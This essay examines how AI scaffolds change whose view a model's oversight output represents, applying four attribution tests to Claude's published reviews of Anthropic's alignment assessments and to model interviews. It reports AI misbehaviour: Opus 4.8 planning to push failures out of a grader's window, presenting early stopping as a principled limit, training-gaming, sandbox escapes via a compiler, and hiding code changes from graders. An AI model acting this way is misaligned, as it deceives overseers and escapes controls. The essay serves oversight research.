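# When an AI model's output, passed through a scaffold, still counts as its own contribution to oversight

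## What a scaffold does to a model's output, and four tests of whose view results

A large language model is a trained set of numerical weights that turns input text into output text. People who check AI systems for safety increasingly use that output. They read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, have one model look for faults in another's work, and interview models about their own behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published Claude's review of a system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer releases with a model.

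Little of the text a model contributes to oversight reaches a reader directly. The software around the model, its scaffold, writes the prompts, supplies tools and memory, calls other models and decides what to pass on. An intermediary is any component along the way that can select, rewrite, score or replace the text, such as a second model that shortens the first one's reasoning or a program that keeps one draft out of five. An intermediary may well improve the text, but the text may also then reflect the intermediary's judgement where the reader expects the model's. In both cases, the final text is usually attributed to the model.

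### From the prompt to the published text

Engineers have not agreed on terms. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) says that "scaffold" came into use for what a developer assembles before the model runs, such as the standing instructions and tool definitions, and that "harness" increasingly means the whole layer around the model, though it has no agreed definition. The two are hard to separate in practice because the running system keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. Below, "scaffold" means the whole layer, and "harness" means a scaffold used to run a model on a test.

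Suppose a safety team asks an AI agent to read a long assessment of a new model and judge whether the evidence supports its conclusion. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, a prompt builder adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text, before the model sees the request. The builder draws on modules for the agent's identity, its memory from earlier sessions, how to use each tool, the runtime environment, behavioural rules and special skills. Each module can bias the review. An identity module that casts the agent as a strict auditor may lead it to raise more objections than one that casts it as a helpful colleague, and the model cannot consider a document that the builder leaves out.

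The scaffold then calls the model. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the surrounding software draws one, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can yield different reviews. The scaffold sets the amount of randomness and may request several reviews and keep one. It also picks the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and it counts the routing rules that assign subtasks to different models as part of the harness. A router or a safeguard can therefore send the request to a fallback model instead of the one the team chose.

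The control loop next sorts the output. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the model's text leads to either a final delivery or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness appends the result to the context, the text that the model reads on its next turn. If the model searches the assessment for "deception", the search tool selects which passages to return, and the model's next paragraph is based on them. The agent may also start a subagent, another model instance that it instructs, to check the statistics in one chapter. The subagent may return a short report that leaves out the pages it read and the doubts it considered and dropped.

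The same harness also checks the length of the context after each tool result. If a long job pushes it past a threshold, the harness triggers compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a shorter version before the loop continues. If the shorter version omits an objection the model raised, the model proceeds as if it had never raised it.

Once the model delivers its review, other components can work on the text without the model's involvement. A summariser, a model that shortens another model's text, may cut twelve pages to one, choosing which objections to keep and rewording them. A critic, a model that looks for faults in an output and reports them to a human or another model, may mark an objection as unfounded, and the scaffold can then delete the objection or ask for a new draft. Finally, a person edits the page, chooses excerpts and puts a name at the top.

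*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler account, in which all reasoning belongs to the model and the harness does not evaluate or revise its outputs. That fits a bare loop that only runs tools, but not a scaffold with compaction or a critic, which act on the content of what the model wrote. Even a bare loop controls what the model reads. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to current systems in describing an agent as a model operating inside a harness rather than a model with attachments.

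Some of what looks most like a model's own thinking also starts with the scaffold. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five common components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. In that study, planning is an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, and reflection is a self-evaluation prompt that the scaffold appends after each step. The model writes the plan and the self-criticism, but only when the scaffold prompts it to. Each component can be on or off, so one model yields 2⁵ = 32 different systems, and a reader might know any of them by the model's name.

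### Three uses of the output

How much any of this matters depends on what the overseer wants the text for.

Some output serves as evidence about the model itself. When an interviewer asks a model whether it would hide a mistake from its operator, the answer matters because the same weights will run in deployment. If a summariser changes "possibly, under pressure" to "no", the interviewer learns about the summariser instead of the model. Fact-checking the "no" does not solve this, because the answer's value depended on the model having produced it. Authorship matters most for this use, but it is not sufficient, because the right weights can still produce an inaccurate account of the reasoning behind an answer. Experiments on faithfulness try to detect such inaccuracies.

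Other output is a judgement about something outside the model, such as a piece of code, a proof or a safety report. If a review objects that a table counts forty test runs twice, a reader can check the table. A correct objection is useful even if a summariser added it. Authorship matters more when nobody can check the claim, because the reader then has to rely on the reviewer's track record, which is no evidence for a sentence the summariser contributed. It also matters when an overseer counts how many reviewers agree. Three favourable reviews offer little more assurance than one if the same summariser composed all three verdicts.

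A benchmark score measures the performance of the model and harness that were tested together. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, warns that without a shared vocabulary for scaffolds, researchers cannot trace differences in behaviour to particular design choices. It also says that the confounding of scaffold design with model capability goes unacknowledged. A company that will deploy the same combination can take the score more or less as it stands, but learning what the model could do in a different harness requires further tests.

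When a model reviews its own developer's safety report, its objections are claims about the report, which outsiders may be able to check. They are also evidence about how readily the model objects. A summariser that makes the wording more polite can remove that evidence while keeping every factual claim.

### What "the model's own view" can mean

Calling a text "the model's view" assumes that there is a view and that it belongs to a particular entity. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers speaks of quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. With these terms, we can ask which entity has a quasi-belief without deciding whether that entity has a mind in the full sense.

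On the most literal reading, the view belongs to the weights, since they are what a developer trains, names and releases, and what a safety assessment is meant to describe. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, recount three objections from Chalmers to treating the model as the individual. The first is that a model, in the sense of an architecture plus weights, is an abstract function that need not run anywhere. The second is that it stays the same while a conversation develops. The third is that it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it.

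Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation on whatever hardware, one of the strongest alternatives. Their argument relies on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on internal information from earlier tokens. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying a 128-dimensional signal. A transcript preserves far less information. If these links hold a view together, a scaffold breaks it in identifiable places. For example, when a subagent sends its report, the parent instance receives text but none of the internal state behind it, so the parent is more like a colleague with good notes than the instance that did the reading.

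A router is a harder case because it can switch models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers treats the conversation's thread as the individual, a sequence of instances that each take over the context from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that such a conversation involves several minds, one for each model. An overseer who wants to learn about a particular model has reason to side with Beckmann and Butlin, whichever view of minds is correct, because a fallback model's answer is poor evidence about the model it replaced.

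A different tradition attributes the view to the character that the model presents. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a dialogue agent as continuing a script that opens with a description of a helpful assistant, so its replies are what such an assistant would plausibly say. On this account, the underlying model is a simulator without beliefs or goals, and there is no truer voice beneath its characters. The paper illustrates the point with the game of twenty questions. An agent that claims to have thought of an object answers yes or no consistently and names an object at the end. If the user regenerates that last reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one.

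The paper concerns models before any fine-tuning, and the evidence has since changed. Beckmann and Butlin cite research on persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activations that organise its dispositions, as evidence that training can produce coherent and repeatable characters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) goes further. It argues that it is plausible that characters are real entities with minds, because nobody can predict a conversation efficiently without attributing mental states to them. A character in this sense arises between the user and the model, and it can persist even if several models take turns producing it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Keeling and Street oppose, holds that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because each step is a separate processing event, perhaps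 in another data centre, and only the transcript connects them. If Keeling and Street are right, a fallback model that stays in character continues the character's view. That would not help an overseer much, because the character could persist after the weights under examination had stopped producing the output.

One can also assign the view to the whole system. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) denies that a bare model has beliefs, since it only predicts sequences of words, but he thinks it makes sense to ask whether the complete system has them. For a simple question-answering system, his answer is still no. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, give the best-known argument for counting things outside the head as part of a cognitive system. They argue that if a part of the world works as a process we would call cognitive if it happened in the head, then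 it is part of the cognitive process. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. He believes that the museum is on 53rd Street because that is the address in his notebook. A twin who is physically identical from the skin inwards, but whose notebook has 51st Street, believes that the museum is there instead.

A memory file that an agent consults throughout its work closely resembles Otto's notebook, but a summariser that runs after the agent has finished does not. Clark and Chalmers describe a two-way interaction between the person and the external part, whereas the reviewing model never reads the summary and so cannot be influenced by it. According to the Wikipedia article *The Extended Mind*, the notebook counts as Otto's memory partly because he automatically endorses what he finds in it. The reviewing model has had no chance to endorse the summary.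 The extended-mind argument therefore gives some support to treating memory and tools as part of whatever formed the view, but very little to treating a downstream editor that way. If someone still holds that the reviewer and summariser share the verdict, the model's name alone is the wrong label for it.

Another position is that models have output but no views. An overseer who accepts it can still ask which weights produced a sentence and whether they would produce it again. For practical purposes, a claim can count as "the model's own view" if the named weights produce it in a stated context, produce it again on reruns, and output agreement when prompted with the final wording. People who hold any of these positions could use that definition, though some would object to the word "view".

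Human talk has a similar ambiguity. In the chapter "Footing" of *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In casual conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but when an interpreter translates a politician's speech at a conference, the interpreter is the animator, an aide may be the author, and only the politician is the principal.

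In the safety team's case, the interface that displays the summariser's output is the animator. The summariser and the reviewing model share the author's role, since the summariser chose the words but many of the sentiments came from the reviewing model. The principal is harder to identify, because Goffman had in mind someone active in a social role, such as a member of an office or an association. The organisation that publishes the review occupies such a role, but a model does not obviously do so.

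### Four tests, and an invented example

Four tests can turn these distinctions into things an overseer can look up or measure. They are provisional tools for comparing cases, and no study has validated them.

The source test identifies which weights produced the words that the reader sees. Logs show this, if the scaffold keeps them, and the source may differ from sentence to sentence. This test is the easiest to run, but its result is also the easiest to read too much into. If the summariser is another instance of the reviewing model, every word comes from the named weights, yet the summary can still omit half the review.

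The swap test measures whether replacing the model or replacing the intermediary changes the final verdict more often. Over a set of cases, let d(M) be the share in which the verdict changes when only the model is replaced, and d(I) the share in which it changes when only the intermediary is replaced. If d(I) is larger than d(M), the verdict depends more on the intermediary. Sampling alone changes some verdicts, so the tester should also rerun the unchanged system and record how often its verdict flips. The result also depends on the choice of substitutes, because a close relative of the original model will seldom change the verdict, which makes the original look unimportant.

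Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose a broader version of this reasoning, called layer attribution. They recommend varying an agent's prompts, roles, objectives and rules. Behaviour that persists through these changes suggests a source in the agent's foundations, such as its architecture or learned representations, and behaviour that shifts suggests a source in the conditions around it. In a similar thought experiment, Clark and Chalmers observe that changing the external part while keeping the internal structure may change behaviour completely, and they take this as a reason to count the external part as a component of the thinking system. A large d(I) would fit that reading too, and it would also mean that the verdict is weak evidence about the model alone.

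The preservation test checks which of the model's claims, doubts and objections survive in the final text, and what an intermediary has added. The tester lists the points in the original and final texts and matches them. Recall is the share of the original points that survive, and precision is the share of the final points that come from the original. Matching requires judgement because two statements can share a topic but differ in force, such as "the sample may be too small to support this" and "the sample is small".

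In the endorsement test, the tester shows the model the final text and checks whether it accepts that text as its view, and does so consistently across runs. Consistency matters because, as in the twenty-questions example, a single acceptance may be one of several answers the model could have generated. As a control, the tester can also show the model a version with a key claim reversed. If the model accepts that version too, its acceptance carries no information.

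In an invented example, a reviewer model reads a safety assessment and raises 10 concerns. A summariser then writes a one-page version with 7 concerns and a verdict on whether the assessment is adequate. Six of the 7 concerns match the reviewer's and 1 is new. Recall, the share of the reviewer's concerns that the summary keeps, is 6/10, or 60 per cent. Precision, the share of the summary's concerns that came from the reviewer, is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Neither figure accounts for how serious each concern is. The 4 omitted concerns could all be minor, or they could include an objection that should have stopped a release.

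The tester then runs the system on 100 assessments. Replacing the reviewer changes the verdict in 8 cases, and replacing the summariser changes it in 30. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two rates, roughly 4 to 15 per cent and 22 to 40 per cent, don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With these substitutes, the verdict depends more on the summariser than on the reviewer. If rerunning the unchanged system also flipped the verdict in 6 or 7 cases, the reviewer's identity would hardly matter.

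The source test also shows that the summariser wrote every word on the page. The endorsement test needs care, because a reviewer model that sees only the summary can't tell that 4 concerns are missing and may accept it. It is fairer to show the reviewer its original list alongside the summary and repeat the question over many runs. On these results, the concerns on the page are mostly the reviewer's and the verdict is largely the summariser's, so a heading that credits the whole page to the reviewer would mislead readers about the verdict, which most of them look at first.

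### Attribution and accountability

All four tests concern attribution, or where a judgement came from. Who must answer for it is a separate matter. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) develops this distinction for work that people produce together with AI, where the contributions blend until nobody can separate them from the finished product. Ye calls this contribution dissolution. For Ye, the danger is an "unowned judgment", a consequential evaluation or decision that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution will stand behind.

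Ye's main case is peer review. A reviewer may use a model to polish a report that she worked out herself, or may submit a model's objections that she could not explain if the paper's author challenged them. An AI detector cannot tell these cases apart. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, set up two reviewing tracks for 2026, one that prohibited language models and one that allowed them for comprehension and polishing. It later used hidden prompts to look for violations of the prohibition and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye accepts that such rules have a place, but argues that detection reveals little about which judgements a reviewer delegated and whether she could defend them. A model-generated criticism may be acceptable if the reviewer has assessed it independently and agrees with it.

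A trace can show that an objection began with a model and passed through two rewrites, but Ye treats such traces only as evidence for deciding who is responsible, not as enough to settle it. Instead of exhaustive records, the paper proposes ownership checkpoints. An institution identifies the judgements that matter most, such as the assessment of novelty or the final recommendation in peer review, and requires a named person to understand each one, endorse it and take responsibility for correcting it. Ye also warns that formal responsibility can fall on the nearest human even when that person had little real control.

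Ye writes about people who use AI tools. The argument fits less easily when models in a scaffold edit other models, because they may make a whole chain of judgements before any person reads one. The distinction still applies in both directions. A developer can be fully accountable for a review it had no part in writing. And in the invented case above, a complete log could show which component produced each sentence even if nobody at the organisation could explain the verdict or why four concerns were missing.

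## Claude's published reviews of Anthropic's alignment assessments, and its interviews

Anthropic's system cards contain an alignment assessment, a chapter on whether the new model hides goals, deceives users, undermines safeguards or does other things its developer did not intend. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and the pair Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the chapter includes a Claude model's short review of a draft, under the heading "Claude's review of this assessment". (Fable and Mythos are one underlying model, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.) Anthropic presents the review as an experimental extra check on the chapter's accuracy and completeness.

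Anthropic publishes most of the prompt, names the reviewer and responds to its criticisms, so outsiders can trace more of how the model's output became the published review than they usually can. They still can't trace all of it, and some of the gaps affect the review's value.

### The review of the Opus 4.8 assessment

For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model, review the alignment assessment. The instance received a near-final draft of the chapter and could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including those where the vast majority of staff discussion of the assessment took place. It could also direct subagents to investigate particular questions.

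In the prompt, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare the draft with the internal discussions and say whether it contained material misrepresentations, left out important concerns or fell short in some other important way. The model was to concentrate on high-level matters and ignore typos. Anthropic said it did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims it could not stand behind with reasonable confidence, but otherwise preferred to be as transparent as possible. It also asked for a short summary of the model's opinion that would be fit to publish under the same limits.

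An operational note with the prompt told Mythos Preview to avoid reading or anchoring on discussion of earlier reviews and pointed out places where it might run into them. Anthropic says the note was necessary because, without it, the model found its own review of the Opus 4.7 chapter and by default produced a very similar one. The two chapters describe different models with different problems, so fresh readings of the evidence would be unlikely to produce nearly the same text.

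With the note in place, Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and reported no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission. It credited the draft with prominently disclosing the trend that had worried staff most, Opus 4.8's increasing speculation in its reasoning text about how a grader would score its work. The draft concluded that this speculation had not affected the model's outward behaviour, but Mythos Preview wanted a clearer acknowledgement that no evaluation specifically tests for training-gaming, in which a model aims at whatever it expects training to reward. It also wanted the draft to say more about a habit of stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation. Interpretability work, which examines a model's internal activations, reportedly suggested that the model knew it was taking a shortcut, and the draft did not clearly connect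 that evidence with the complaints from pilot users. Finally, Mythos Preview recommended confirming that a claim about late training transcripts came from a check of the version Anthropic was going to ship.

Anthropic replied that the review was broadly reasonable and that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. It did not mention any changes to the draft. The published list of key findings still includes the claim that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", without the caveat Mythos Preview had asked for. The published list of pilot feedback includes early stopping but not the interpretability evidence.

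The criticism about training-gaming deserved more than that. In the same chapter, Anthropic describes a case from internal use in which a grader, another language model, read the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript and told it to continue if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 decided that the grader was wrong, and planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's window. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare, and its conclusion concerns overall rates, so one case does not refute it. But a dedicated evaluation would count this kind of behaviour.

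### Four reviews compared

The table compares the four reviews. For Opus 4.7 it follows the account on the technology site allthings.how.

| Card | Reviewer | Main criticisms | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Time pressure; open questions about evaluation awareness; less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases | Broad agreement |
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | No test for training-gaming; early stopping not tied to interpretability evidence; one claim to confirm for the shipped version | Calls the review broadly reasonable; agrees that better measurements are desirable |
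| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model directs other agents; understated figures on confident claims later retracted; inconsistencies in the draft | Calls the review broadly reasonable; plans multi-agent analysis and new measures of overconfidence |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Two observations related to a sandbox incident covered only in aggregate; a borderline audit result left out; incomplete list of blind spots | Agrees with the broad conclusions; defends each omission |

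The prompts and the access to Slack and subagents are nearly identical for the last three. In all three, Anthropic asked a model to review the assessment of a different model.

The authorship of the Opus 5 review is partly unclear. The text is in Anthropic's voice. It begins by explaining that "we asked a Claude model" to review the draft, and it calls Mythos 5 "the reviewer". Its last sentence is "We made revisions in response to this review." Anthropic's caption crediting the text to Mythos 5 follows that sentence, so the sentence is apparently part of the model's text. But a reviewer normally cannot report revisions made in response to a review it is still writing. Mythos 5 may have written the sentence in advance for Anthropic to confirm, it may have seen a revised draft, or Anthropic staff may have added the sentence. In the section, Anthropic does not say which of these happened or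 list the revisions. In Goffman's terms, a model is the author of most of these words and Anthropic is their principal, since only Anthropic can be committed to having revised its own document.

Readers can partly check how Anthropic responded to the criticisms. Mythos 5 had recommended that Anthropic acknowledge the limited coverage of multi-agent settings in its automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated test conversations. In the next card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states in the chapter's introduction that the audit has relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios, though this does not prove that the review caused the change. The criticism about retracted claims had less visible effect. Anthropic's published list of pilot feedback for Opus 5 begins with overconfident claims and "theatrical retractions", but it omits the internal measurements that Mythos 5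 said the draft had understated.

Mythos 5's review in the Mythos 5.1 card gave readers information that the rest of the chapter had left obscure. An outside partner had found that Fable 5.1, in one of thousands of trials, used a compiler to retrieve files from outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during the test. Mythos 5 pointed out that staff had grouped this incident with two other observations of "resourceful-but-concerning behavior", which the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that those two observations also came from external partners, that describing them would require third-party approval, and that neither was as concerning as the incident it had reported. Outsiders cannot verify this reply, but they would not have known to ask about the two observations without the review.

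Anthropic's other replies vary in strength. It said it left one audit result out of the summary because the result was within noise, which is a reasonable ground. Mythos 5 had also complained that the list of the audit's blind spots omitted some gaps that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that behavioural evaluations are inherently limited because some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise. Even if that is right, readers would want the list to include this limitation.

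### How far the published opinion is the reviewer's

The source test gives a mostly clear result, because the captions name the weights and the review in the Mythos 5.1 card ends by stating that Mythos 5 is a different model from those under evaluation. The heading is less helpful, because a reader who sees only "Claude's review" may suppose that the assessed model reviewed its own assessment, or that all Claude models share one outlook. Claude models' measured behaviour differs a good deal. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos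 5.2. These figures show that a reader can infer little about an individual model from the family name, though they do not make Mythos 5 a dishonest reviewer. The captions also do not name the subagents, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewer relied on other weights.

The preservation test is harder to run because Anthropic asked the model to evaluate the draft and to write a short summary of its opinion, but published only the summary. Readers do not have any fuller evaluation, the subagents' reports, the reviewer's reasoning, the list of channels it could search or the full wording of the operational note, so they cannot calculate what share of the reviewer's concerns appear in the summary. Some phrases suggest that the summaries omit details. The Opus 5 review, for instance, mentions "a handful of internal inconsistencies" without identifying any.

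The publication limits may also have led Mythos Preview to leave out doubts before anyone edited the text. The rule against disclosing trade secrets would affect few conclusions about honesty, but the rule against insufficiently substantiated claims is more of a problem because the reviewer had to apply it to its own opinion. For example, if Mythos Preview suspected from the tone of several Slack threads that staff had more doubts than the draft reported, it might be unable to prove this, and a prompt requesting claims Anthropic can stand behind would discourage it from including the suspicion. A human auditor faces similar rules in a public opinion, but can usually put less well-supported concerns in a private letter to management. Mythos Preview may have done something comparable in unpublished material.

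Subagents add another stage of selection. In the Opus 5 review, Mythos 5 warns that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested Opus 5 could relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them. Mythos 5 had subagents available when it wrote this, but Anthropic does not give a corresponding measurement for it. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Mythos 5 states that it spot-checked quantitative claims against the underlying data and that they matched. It does not report how many claims it checked or how it chose them.

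Nobody has run the swap test on these reviews, but Anthropic came close to running half of it in the Opus 4.8 case. It kept the model the same and changed one instruction, and the model wrote a new review instead of a near copy of an old one. The prompt and the search results had a large effect. Nobody has run the other half, which would change only the model. The reviewer changed from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 between the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards, but the draft under review changed too, so the two effects cannot be separated.

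The prompt also affected the wording of the reviews. Anthropic began by saying that it would like the chapter to be "a broadly accurate summary", and Mythos Preview called it a broadly accurate and candid summary. Anthropic asked about "material misrepresentations", and Mythos 5 later concluded that its reservations did not amount to one. The prompt's author therefore supplied the standard and some of the language of the verdict. This is no sign of bad faith, since answers often repeat the terms of the question.

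The overall verdict is favourable in the Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards. The chapters may have deserved it, or this prompt with these reviewers might produce a favourable verdict on most drafts, including bad ones. Staff could test this by planting errors in a draft that contradict the internal record, running the review as usual and counting how many the model finds. The trial would have to be fairly large. A reviewer that found 10 of 10 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 0.05. Finding 59 of 59 would lower that limit to about 5 per cent. None of the three sections includes such a trial.

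The published reviews also don't include repeat runs, which the endorsement test would require. If the reviewer raises a concern in half of its runs, a single run will miss it half the time, but five independent runs will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. The reviewer also judged a near-final draft. For Opus 5, the text refers to later revisions, so the reviewer's opinion concerns a version that the public has never seen. Anthropic could show several fresh instances the final chapter and the original criticisms, then publish how many consider those criticisms resolved.

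It is unclear whether Anthropic would print a hostile review. It said in the prompt that it wanted to publish the model's view, but it also wrote the prompt, received the answer and decided what to put in the card. Publishing the review regularly gives outsiders some protection because they would notice if a card left it out, though not if Anthropic ran the review three times and chose the mildest. The printed criticisms are still useful because they name particular weaknesses, often ones that readers can look up elsewhere in the chapter, and Anthropic had little reason to invent them. The favourable verdict deserves less weight because it depends on a record that only insiders can read and a prompt that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to vary.

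### Reviewers from the same family

Critics of the cards also object that most of the evaluators come from one model family. Models with similar training may make similar mistakes, so a second Claude model may agree with the first because both have missed the same thing.

The objection applies to the whole assessment as well as to the review. For Opus 5, Anthropic used tools running on Opus 4.8 to summarise training transcripts. In the behavioural audit, the investigators were a Mythos model and a variant of Opus 4.8 with reduced harmlessness training, and Mythos 5 scored the conversations. Mythos 5 then reviewed the chapter that reported those scores. If it had missed some kind of bad behaviour as judge, it would probably miss it again as reviewer. People also reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand and examined noteworthy claims that Claude models had made about other models, but models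 had often helped decide which claims were noteworthy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault with probability p = 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in p² = 4 per cent of cases. If their mistakes have correlation ρ, the joint rate is p² + ρp(1 − p), which is 12 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 20 per cent at ρ = 1, where the second reviewer adds nothing. Adding reviewers from the same model family therefore helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

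Anthropic's measurements of self-preference partly answer the objection. The test compares the scores a model gives transcripts when told that Claude wrote them with the scores it gives otherwise. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports a clear bias in Haiku 4.5, an older small model. The bias was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. In the later card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote the transcript, which implies that Mythos 5 did not. The two models that reviewed the four assessments therefore have little or no measured self-preference of this kind. On this measure, Mythos 5.1 would be a slightly worse choice for future reviews.

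Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarise training transcripts from Opus 4.8 and to score the summaries for concerning behaviour. Opus 4.7's leniency would matter if the tool labelled the transcripts as coming from a Claude model, or if Opus 4.7 could guess that they did.

A small self-preference score does not rule out shared blind spots. The test changes the label but not the kind of text, so it measures favouritism towards a name. The test would not detect a model that is equally lenient with Claude's habits under either label because it shares them. Scoring a transcript is also a different task from comparing a chapter with months of staff discussion, where the relevant bias might be towards Anthropic's account of events.

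Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's internal evaluations have blind spots. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not these internal evaluations, caught the recent cyber-evaluation incidents and the compiler case. After the compiler case, the partner searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit on the same test. Model evaluators are not solely to blame for these failures, since people designed the internal tests. But the review could not have made up for them, because the reviewer was comparing the chapter with what staff had already discussed. The reviewer can find a concern that staff noticed and left out, but has little chance of finding one that nobody at the company noticed.

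Outside testers are a better remedy for that gap than another Claude review. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (an independent evaluator) and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. A developer could also have another company's model review the same draft and record. Confidentiality makes this difficult with internal Slack messages, but the developer could run a model with public weights on its own hardware.

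### Interviews with models

Authorship matters more in an interview than in a review, because the answers are evidence about the model itself.

Anthropic's behavioural audit consists partly of interviews that one model conducts with another. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions from a largely handwritten list of about 1,600 scenarios. In each session, the investigator model plays the user, writes the system prompt and can make up tool results. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different question. A separate judge then scores the target on several dozen dimensions, and the charts in the card show the average scores across all sessions.

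The source test can fail inside such a transcript. The investigator may insert complete turns in the target's voice to see whether the target continues in the same way. Anthropic scores this susceptibility separately, and it is a legitimate test of whether a model can recover from a bad start. But a reader who saw an unmarked excerpt could attribute the investigator's sentences to the target. The judge produces the scores. Anthropic warns that their absolute values are often difficult to interpret and recommends them mainly for comparing models. Such comparisons are fairly safe if the judge's errors affect every model equally. That is less certain when the judge is also one of the models compared, as Mythos 5 was.

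Anthropic also interviews models for its system cards' welfare assessments, which cover whether a model might have interests of its own and how it describes its situation. allthings.how reports that Opus 4.7 rated its circumstances at 4.49 out of 7 in automated interviews, which is about half a point above the midpoint if the scale starts at 1.

A figure with two decimal places is almost certainly an average, which doesn't show how consistent the answers were. A model that answers 4 in half of its interviews and 5 in the other half averages about 4.5, as does one that answers 2 in half and 7 in the other half. The first rates its circumstances in a fairly stable way. The second model's average is far from any answer it gave, and an overseer would want to know what distinguished the interviews with high ratings from those with low ones. The figure is a self-report if the interviewed model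 states it, though the wording of the question may influence the answer. If a judge model instead estimates how content the speaker sounds in the conversation, the figure is the judge's reading of the self-report.

Human interviewers describe a model in their own vocabulary. *Overview*, from the same set of summaries as *Section 4b*, describes about 20 hours of sessions that a clinical psychiatrist held with Mythos Preview. The sessions led to a finding of relatively healthy personality organisation, with concerns about aloneness and a discontinuous identity. Mythos Preview used psychological defences in only 2 per cent of responses, compared with 15 per cent for Claude Opus 4. It may well have talked about being alone, but "personality organisation" is a clinician's concept, and someone had to decide which responses counted as defences. On the preservation test, the transcripts would show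 which concerns came from the model, while the diagnosis is the interpreter's addition, even if it is sound. The drop from 15 to 2 per cent is informative only if the same standard applied to both models.

Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, externally assessed Mythos Preview, and *Overview* reports that the assessment corroborated the internal findings. The first version of Anthropic's card gave an outdated account of Eleos's findings. In a list of changes, Anthropic notes that it corrected them to match the most recent version of Eleos's report. The same list includes an item that "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6". People can make both kinds of mistake when copying results between documents, even with no summariser model involved.

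Even a perfectly recorded interview can leave doubt about what the answers mean. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, explains that Claude models undergo substantial post-training to make them effective assistants whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. That training could teach a model to describe its circumstances calmly, whether or not the description is accurate. If the interviewed model raises this doubt, training may have produced that answer too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Mythos 5.2. Similar results across releases could reflect a stable disposition, but similar training and similar questions would explain them equally well.

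Questions with checkable answers give some idea of how far to trust a model's answers to questions that can't be checked. In one such test, Anthropic took records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader, and asked models to summarise the work without asking directly about the changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model will disclose bad conduct it can read about in a transcript. The test didn't require introspection, so whether models can report accurately on their internal states is a separate experimental question.

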